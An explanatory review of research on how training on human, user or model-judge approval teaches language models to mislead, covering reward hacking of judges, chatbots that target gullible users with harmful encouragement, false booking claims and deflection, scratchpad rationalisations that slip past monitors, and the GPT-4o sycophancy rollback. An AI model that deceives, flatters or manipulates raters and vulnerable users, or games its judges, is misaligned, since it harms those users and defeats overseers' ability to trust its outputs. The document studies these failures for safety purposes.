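### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The model in training received only the start of each passage, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens. In roughly 86 to 88 percent of cases, GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to settle the question.

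A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, so only its arguments can improve. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared.

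The missing text doesn't explain everything. When they truncated the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts had already removed the hacking, and they didn't find out which. They also tested only one of the two reading rewards and did not repeat the study with human raters.

In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that they had neither prompted the model to deceive anyone nor rewarded it for doing so. A commenter objected that their paper had presented its setup as standard practice and contrasted it with studies that use rewards designed to be hacked. An appendix table in their paper shows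 that the reward model's inputs didn't include the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the implications.

The critics are more convincing about the reading task. It shows what happens when nobody who assigns the reward can check the answer, a situation that does occur but that a developer would normally try to avoid. The programming result is stronger. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. They also don't dispute the general danger, and point out that training on users' own feedback has already produced misleading behavior in deployed products.

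### Selection for persuasiveness

A model can learn all of this behavior without wanting to fool anyone. If an argument with invented statistics scores higher than one without, training makes the model more likely to invent statistics, whether or not it represents the rater's beliefs. Intent is even less plausible on the reading task, because the passages were truncated, so the model could rarely have known the right answer and had little to conceal.

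A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained the same models with the same algorithm but rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less. The flawed reward had therefore taught the models to mislead.

Researchers also tested the RLHF-trained programming model with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector did little better than chance, though it had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. This result fits the view that the programming model had no deliberate plan for the detector to find, but the detector may not work outside the case it was built for.

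Evidence of intent would have to show that a model's dishonesty depends on what it believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports something like this. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model to believe either that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership demands honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership demands finishing the task. A copy from early in reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise 40 percent of the time under the first belief and 24 percent under the second. A copy from late in training broke it only 9 percent of the time under the second belief, and the difference between its rates under the two beliefs was much larger. A second task, in which the model could falsify logs, showed the same pattern. These results come much closer to showing intent than anything in the 2024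 study, and they suggest that further training can turn habitual dishonesty into something more like a strategy.

Other work on newer models finds that the effect of training depends on whether deception helps with the task. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 models before and after instruction-tuning, which includes RLHF. In a housing conversation where deception helped, tuning increased it by 32 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model and 235 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model. In cooperative tasks, tuning reduced deception by up to 70 percent when the topic was nutrition and up to 24 percent when it was charity. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made models much more indifferent to whether their statements were true.

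### When the rater is a language model

A model judge can spend longer on each answer than a hurried human rater, but it can be just as easy to persuade. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics. Each model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning. In the main experiment, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

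Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. A Gemma judge went from accepting 76 percent of them to 92 percent, and a Llama judge from 48 to 57. When three judges from different model families had to agree, they still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44. Length didn't explain the increase, since the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average after training. The increase disappeared when Zhou rewarded answers for being correct instead of for being accepted.

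The gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy has a simple formula:

gap = (share of answers that are wrong × share of those accepted) − (share of answers that are right × share of those rejected).

The gap can therefore never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the same model could reason step by step, it got about 84 percent of answers right, and the gap after training was only 9 points. A strong model working on easy problems has few errors to disguise, so the danger is greatest near the limit of its ability, where overseers also need the most help.

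Zhou found that telling the judge to solve the problem itself and then compare did little, and it still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut this to 1.2 percent. A judge that really works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false approval rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This is similar to hiding a refund proposal from the manager until she has said what she would do. Both methods require the reviewer to be able to solve the problem alone, so the bound offers no useful guarantee when the work is beyond the judge's ability.

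Judges that reason at length before scoring seem a more general answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested them, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and training smaller judges to imitate its scores. Models trained against small judges that scored answers directly soon hacked them, so the small judges' scores rose while the large model's fell. Models trained against small judges that reasoned first earned high scores from both their judges and the large model, which looked like success.

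The trained models scored well partly because they had learned a formula for avoiding the request while convincing the judge that this was the proper response. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model used this formula to beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, and ranked above several much stronger models. The judges' instructions already included a rule against answers that aim to manipulate the score.

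An overseer may not be safe just because it is smarter than whatever generates the options. Here a weak model fooled much stronger judges after a long enough search. Stronger judges do resist cruder tricks better. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to please a small judge with very long replies and needless repetition, which worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. The difference may come from the judges the models practiced on. The small judge in the dialogue study had its own weaknesses, whereas Liu and colleagues had trained theirs to reproduce the large model's reasoning, so it probably picked up some of the large model's blind spots.

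### Asking for the rating after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) blame the timing of feedback. Someone who rates advice right after hearing it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself shapes the prediction. A shopper who wrongly believes, on a chatbot's advice, that a television has 8K resolution will rate the chatbot highly until the television arrives.

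In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a likely outcome before giving a rating. The chatbot advises a shopper, the shopper decides, and a separate model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television meets the shopper's requirement. That model works out the state of the world without access to the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by describing the product more attractively. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

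The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, then tested both on 200 people in a simulated shop. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

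| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally well at first, although one gave them advice that left them worse off on average than buying nothing. Their first ratings of that chatbot were unrelated to true utility, while their first ratings of the other were correlated with it.

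The study found large effects, but its design was limited. Language models supplied all the training feedback, and people only tested the results. After buying, people in the test also learned the same fact that hindsight training had used. People who didn't buy learned nothing further, so hindsight would not have revealed that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

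### When hindsight rewards a longer deception

*MONA* warns against feedback such as hindsight ratings. It recommends basing approval on the overseer's forecast, because an agent can arrange for results to look good.

Suppose the shopping assistant also handles deliveries and writes the follow-up message. If it could keep buyers from noticing that the television isn't 8K, their rating might stay near 3.74, about the same as the honest chatbot's 3.71, instead of falling to 2.65. Hindsight feedback would then no longer favor honesty, and over many purchases it would train the assistant to control what buyers find out.

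Liang and colleagues are right about advice when the AI's part ends with the conversation and the result depends on facts it can't change. For example, a television's resolution is fixed before anyone asks about it, and the buyer will soon find out what it is. In such cases the AI has no second step to hack, and raters who judge the advice immediately do so without the best evidence of whether it was honest.

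The case for forecasts is stronger when the AI keeps acting after its first move, or controls the evidence people will use to judge it. This covers most agents that write code, run a business process or report on their own work. It also covers advice that changes what people want, because someone whose tastes have shifted may approve of the result in hindsight.

Developers could still use outcomes to teach overseers which claims to distrust, while rewarding the agent based only on the overseers' forecasts. Overseers who had seen a few disappointing televisions would know to ask for the specification. But they would mistake undiscovered deceptions for good advice and learn to approve more of them.

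## Chatbots trained on user feedback that targeted susceptible users

The model had no information about the individual raters whom Wen and colleagues hired, so training could only teach it tricks that worked on people in general. But when a company trains a chatbot on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the chatbot often has notes on the user from earlier conversations. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when it can use such notes. The model learned to give dangerous encouragement to users who would reward it and sensible advice to everyone else.

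### Training on simulated clicks

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations, and other language models simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with the updated model. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, since users rarely compare two answers to the same question.

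The study had four settings.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge they already had | To encourage drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, change the subject or talk them out of the booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The conversation that followed a risk they had enjoyed taking | To leave out the dangers, so that more of them took the risk |
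| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost every conversation, apart from some of the risky choices and an existing tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. When the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the original model admitted to a technical problem and offered to try again. The trained model claimed to have found a pass for $50. In a therapy conversation, a chef who had once overdosed on heroin was nervous about a food critic's visit, and the trained model told him that a small dose was a great idea. It also reassured a transplant patient who was thinking of skipping the drug that prevents organ rejection.

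These results surprised the researchers because the method finds new behavior only through random variation. The model had to produce a slightly worse reply by chance before a user could reward it, and its safety training made such replies less likely. A simpler method that imitates the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. The researchers also trained Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Some of the bad behaviors carried over to new situations. For example, a model trained only to advise on risky choices also lied consistently about bookings.

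### Two users in a hundred

In those runs, every user gave "gameable" feedback, meaning that the chatbot could win their approval through harmful behavior. This is implausible for therapy conversations, where many people would value a hard truth. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users with others who rewarded good advice. In the chatbot's notes, they described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

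Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them harmfully while behaving normally with the rest. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Both versions had the same history and sent the same message, but the notes about him differed. The model praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as receptive to feedback about it. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

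Suppose all users rate an honest reply 7 out of 10, while gameable users rate a harmful reply 9 and other users rate it 2. Training on these ratings favors a chatbot that gives harmful replies only to gameable users.

| How the chatbot behaves | Average rating when 2% are gameable |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.00 |
| Harmful with everyone | 2.14 |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 7.04 |

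A chatbot that targets susceptible users gets the highest average rating, but only by 0.04. Because the difference is small and companies want higher ratings, a company would not notice the targeting from the average alone.

The gameable users suffered about as much harm when they were 2 percent of the population as when they were a larger share. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training text is about the city. By this reasoning, even a very small minority of a service's hundred million users could supply plenty of examples.

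But the chatbot also has to recognize these users. In further experiments, the researchers replaced the notes on gullibility with other cues. The model learned to target users whose notes mentioned red objects instead of blue ones, and did so faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. When the only clues were subtle differences in a user's first message, it had trouble telling users apart after one turn but not after two. When gameable and other users opened with identical messages and differed only in their later replies, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

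In these further experiments, half the users were gameable, which makes weak cues much more useful. With the ratings above, a harmful reply increases the chatbot's expected rating only if the chatbot is more than 71 percent sure that the user is gameable. When half of users are gameable, a cue 2.5 times as common among them as among other users is enough to reach that level. When only 2 percent are gameable, the cue has to be more than 120 times as common. The study shows that chatbots can target a tiny minority using obvious cues or a large group using faint ones. It does not show whether they can target a tiny minority using faint cues, which would be hardest to notice, though long conversations could provide a lot of evidence about a user.

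### Why the standard tests found little

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The first test in the table measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of a model's answers. The second measures how much a model's feedback on a piece of work depends on whether the user likes the work or wrote it. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. Lower scores are better.

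| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on a risky choice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

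The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored slightly better than the original, and the model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same. A test question doesn't include notes about a gullible user, so nothing triggers the harmful behavior. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a model sees a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but ordinary feedback created one here.

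Reading real conversations should work much better. If 2 percent of users are gameable, someone who reads 100 random conversations has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one with such a user. But only the company can do this, because outsiders don't have the conversations. A reader of the forum post proposed testing the model with each user's stored notes, and one of the researchers replied that this would be cheap enough to do regularly and would probably catch some of the harm but not all.

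### Safety data and a filtering judge

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of harmless and harmful answers. Even when this material made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, it reduced the harmful behavior only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy talk. But it improved the test scores, as the fourth row of the table shows, so a company that relied on them would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

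The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to screen each conversation before training and discard those it classified as harmful, regardless of the user's rating. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and filtering failed for different reasons in different settings.

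In therapy talk and political questions, the judge recognized most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to produce them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* explains this as extrapolation. Suppose the judge discards everything above 2 on the five-point scale, and users rate replies at level 2 slightly higher than replies at level 1. The model never trains on a reply at level 5, but it learns that more encouragement gets higher ratings, so it goes on to produce replies more encouraging than any it trained on. By the end of training in therapy talk, the judge rejected almost every conversation.

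If this explanation is right, removing harmful examples isn't enough. Developers would also have to make sure users don't consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies, which is much harder to check. The same judge could still protect people if the company ran it on the chatbot's live replies, since it could identify the harmful ones in these two settings.

In booking help and advice on risky choices, the judge often missed the problem. The researchers had given it the failed booking and instructions that hiding errors from the user counts as deception. This stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned instead to steer people away from booking, so that the failure never came up. The user who wanted the festival pass had worried about reading subtitles, and the filtered model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.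 Customers who are talked out of going may never find out that anything went wrong, whereas they would discover a false booking when they arrived.

The judge was a second overseer, so training favored any response that satisfied both the user and the judge, including dishonest ones such as the advice about subtitles.

### Motivated reasoning in the scratchpad

The researchers then asked the trained models to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The models mostly justified the conduct that training had rewarded, which the researchers call "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). For a gullible user addicted to methamphetamine, one model wrote in its scratchpad that he needed the drug to keep his job and that a good therapist would support him. For an otherwise identical user who was open to other ways of managing stress, the same model planned to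 warn him about relapse. When asked in general terms, it answered that recommending drug use is never excusable.

To rule out any honest justification, the researchers wrote a case in which thousands of doctors were certain that the user would die painfully if he took the drug. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one of these, it concluded in its scratchpad that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The remaining attempt was the only one in the study in which reasoning before answering led a model to drop a harmful recommendation.

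Sometimes the chatbot openly described exploitation in its scratchpad. In one case, it wrote that a compulsive shopper was easily influenced and that it would use this to its advantage. Far more often, it claimed to be helping the user. These claims may be more dangerous, because a monitor that searches for stated bad intentions would miss a therapy chatbot that recommends methamphetamine and describes this as help.

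It is less clear that these scratchpads show why the model acted as it did. The model had not been trained with a scratchpad, so it may have been inventing reasons for a habit it already had. The instructions also pressed it to keep asking why it wanted each goal until it declared that it had reached the root. The researchers adopted these instructions because milder ones produced vague answers, but such pressure may also produce melodramatic ones. The scratchpad also changed the model's behavior. In booking help, the trained model normally invented a successful result, but with a scratchpad it only omitted the error.

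### How far the results carry over to real users

Language models, not people, wrote the situations, played the users and gave the ratings, and they also did most of the scoring for harm. The study shows how training changes a chatbot if some users reward bad advice. It doesn't measure how many real people would do so, because the researchers had instructed the simulated users to respond in gameable ways.

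Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic. A real booking tool doesn't fail every time, and people who take a harmful risk don't reliably enjoy it. They reply that they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does, and that a small minority of gameable users is enough. This is a good reply for therapy talk, where they tested small minorities directly, but a weaker one for the risky choices, where the model would have to predict who will enjoy the risk.

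The researchers see an ethical obstacle to repeating the experiment with real users, because it would mean deploying a chatbot that might encourage addicts to relapse. The published 2025 version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* cites Wen and colleagues' study as supporting evidence from people, and argues that paid raters should, if anything, be harder to exploit than users. It also notes that some well-known cases of chatbots encouraging users to do serious harm occurred on platforms that openly optimized for user feedback, though this doesn't establish that the feedback was the cause.

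A later experiment found a smaller effect. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on interactions with users, 10 percent of whom were biased. With the same training method that Williams and colleagues had used, the model's deception rate rose from 27.93 to 31.10 percent. The two results are compatible, because an overall rate could hide a much larger change toward a few users, as it does in the invented ratings above. But a rise of about three points gives no reason to expect that bad feedback will always produce behavior as extreme as in therapy talk.

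The largest uncertainty is model size, because even the 27-billion-parameter model was far less capable than the systems companies now deploy. A stronger model might recognize gameable users from subtler cues, and the researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. A stronger judge might also notice the advice about subtitles. The experiments lasted only one or two turns because training over as many as ten was too unstable to produce more harm. They therefore provide little evidence about manipulation that builds up over months.

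### Finding a weakness and creating one

In therapy conversations, a gameable user is already inclined to reward encouragement, so the chatbot can gain approval by identifying him, without having to change him. By contrast, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can gain approval by changing what a person approves of.

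The usual mathematical model scores every action with a fixed function R. Carroll and colleagues use R_θ instead, where θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgment. The AI's action can alter θ as well as the outside world. An AI can exploit an existing weakness by choosing the action that scores best under the person's current θ, or it can change the person's preferences so that its later actions score better under the new θ. Advice on risky choices falls between the two, because the transplant patient is undecided at first and pleased with himself after skipping the drug.

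In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100, but he rates it at +100 once the AI has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If each rating comes from Bob as he is at the time, the AI scores −100 on the first step and +100 on every later one, so its total is positive from the third step on. Each version of Bob has a consistent view about what the AI should do. The original wants it never to show him such material, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer wants it always to do so.

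Designers therefore have to decide whose judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it has enough steps to profit |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| The person at the start | The AI holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better views, and may still influence them |
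| The person at each moment, with any influence on θ forbidden | Often the AI may do nothing at all |
| The person now, with no regard for the future | Clickbait still pays |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must accept the result as no worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Standard RLHF resembles the second answer, because raters judge a reply after it could have influenced them. Demski's idea of letting Hugh as he is today judge the plan to brainwash him corresponds to the third. The third answer protects the original Bob, but if Bob is already a believer when the AI first meets him, the AI will keep him one and even reconvert him if he drifts away.

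The sixth answer is the short-sighted training behind decoupled approval and MONA. It removes the incentive for slow influence, but it also ignores the later costs of quick influence. For example, clickbait gets clicks right away but erodes viewers' trust over time, which is partly why YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods.

An overseer can appeal to considered approval when an AI exploits an existing weakness. The chef had promised his wife he would stay clean, and on a calmer day he would probably reject the advice he rewarded. This appeal may fail once an AI has changed someone's preferences, because both versions of Bob could think calmly for hours and still disagree with each other.

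Carroll and colleagues point out that the intuition to trust the original Bob comes from the story and not from the numbers. Suppose the AI is instead a fitness coach, and Bob rates exercise at −100 until he has taken it up and at +100 afterwards. The figures are the same, but now most people would side with the later Bob. The most cautious rule, the last in the table, would prevent both the coaching and the conspiracy theories.

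## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what users reward in practice

Williams and colleagues simulated their users because a chatbot trained on real people's clicks might have harmed those people. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. It had trained the new version partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

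### A weekend in use

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

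The update flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case that Bloomberg reported, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

An update like this combines many small changes that OpenAI first tests separately. The company trains the model on good sample answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules of conduct, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations.

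The weight given to such a signal matters a great deal. Suppose the older signals together give a candid answer a score of 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8.

| Weight of clicks in the total reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

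In this invented example, training favors candor until clicks make up 40 percent of the reward, and flattery after that. OpenAI gave no weights in either post, but the example fits its explanation that the changes together weakened a primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Several changes that each dilute the main signal a little can together make training favor flattery, even if none of them would have done so alone.

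### Why the release checks passed it

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on its standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

The A/B test could hardly have detected the problem. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These all measure whether people like the model, and training had just rewarded it for being liked.

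Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style and never explicitly named sycophancy. They were comparing the model's conduct with a written standard, while users were reacting to replies about their own lives. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update on the strength of favorable numbers despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

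OpenAI was in a position to know the dates, the added signal, the test results and the testers' unease, but its explanation of the cause is a conjecture, which it hedges in the second post. Its "early assessment" was that the changes "may have" combined to make the model more sycophantic, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

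The two posts also differ on the role of clicks. In the first, OpenAI described them as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it said this update added the click-based reward. Both could be true if earlier models had learned from clicks in some other way, but OpenAI didn't explain. Retraining the model with the same changes except the click signal would test whether the flattery disappears, but OpenAI reported no such run. The incident therefore supports the theory that training on users' approval causes sycophancy, but it doesn't show that the clicks were the cause in this case.

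The GPT-4o update is stronger evidence about release checks. OpenAI, a well-resourced company, approved the model after its usual tests, then announced a rollback four days after the rollout began.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first post said that OpenAI would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but OpenAI did not promise to stop training on clicks.

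Giving weight to long-term satisfaction would discourage flattery that people come to regret. But training a chatbot to maximize satisfaction over months would bring back the incentive to influence users slowly, which short-sighted training removes. The risk depends largely on whether OpenAI meant to reward long-run results directly or only to judge single replies with the long run in mind, and the post doesn't make this clear.

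### How Claude's users rated risky conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published evidence on what its own users reward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users, which they define as leading users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

They analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as coding help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

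Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have some 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

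Claude endorsed what users already suspected far more often than it invented false beliefs. When some users said they were targets of coordinated surveillance or had a divine mission, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" as the story grew. Others asked whether a partner was abusive, and Claude gave a verdict, or they asked for a message to send, and Claude wrote a complete script. Users rarely pushed back. Anthropic concludes that they "are not being passively manipulated", since they ask for these replies and Claude obliges. This fairly describes who takes the initiative. But even when a user asks for it, a reply that confirms a delusion wins approval by damaging the judgment behind that approval.

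To find out what users approve of, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample, more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share in the whole sample.

| Kind of conversation | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average |
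| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment or taken an action against their own values | Well below average |

The rows of the table describe different conversations and, for the most part, presumably different people, because nobody rated the same conversation twice. The table therefore can't show whether people enjoyed the advice, acted on it and then marked it down. Some probably did, since users who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them wrote things like "it wasn't me". The classifier also treated expressions of regret as a sign that harm had occurred, so the low ratings in the last row follow partly from how the researchers defined the group.

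The row on false beliefs is more troubling because few of the users had regrets. These users had ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or lost money, and most of them still held the beliefs. Hindsight feedback would not help here because someone convinced that his colleagues are spying on him, unlike the buyer of a disappointing television, may never discover the mistake. He will keep approving of the chatbot that agreed with him.

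Whether such ratings corrupt training depends on how a company uses them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that the company had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, sampled up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the answer the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies among the chosen answers hardly changed as the number of samples grew, though it should have risen if the preference model favored such replies.

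This preference model was better than the raw clicks would suggest, but it did nothing to discourage the behavior. The true effect could be smaller than measured, because the prompts were artificial and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. That model sometimes passed a reply only because the reply ended with a phrase like "but you know best".

### The same conflict with a flattering or a candid adviser

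Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary use can't establish that flattery causes approval. People who want confirmation may be more likely to press thumbs up whatever the reply says, and people who press either button are an unusual group. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the mix of topics doesn't explain it. But they could not observe how the same user would have rated a more candid reply. Testing for a causal effect requires assigning replies to users at random.

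Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up one chatbot to flatter users about as much as leading commercial models do, and another not to flatter them.

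Participants then rated how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things. The table shows the ratings of participants with the flattering adviser relative to those with the candid one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
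| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The two effects were smallest in the most realistic setting, at about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Those are still large effects for one short conversation about an event people had lived through.

Participants also trusted the flattering adviser more, rated its replies higher and were more inclined to come back to it. In their 2025 preprint, which covers the first and third experiments, Cheng and colleagues reported that quality ratings were about 9 percent higher in both. They also found that the flattering adviser mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and gave less consideration to that person's point of view. The effect may come from these omissions, in which case the adviser could produce it without saying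 anything false.

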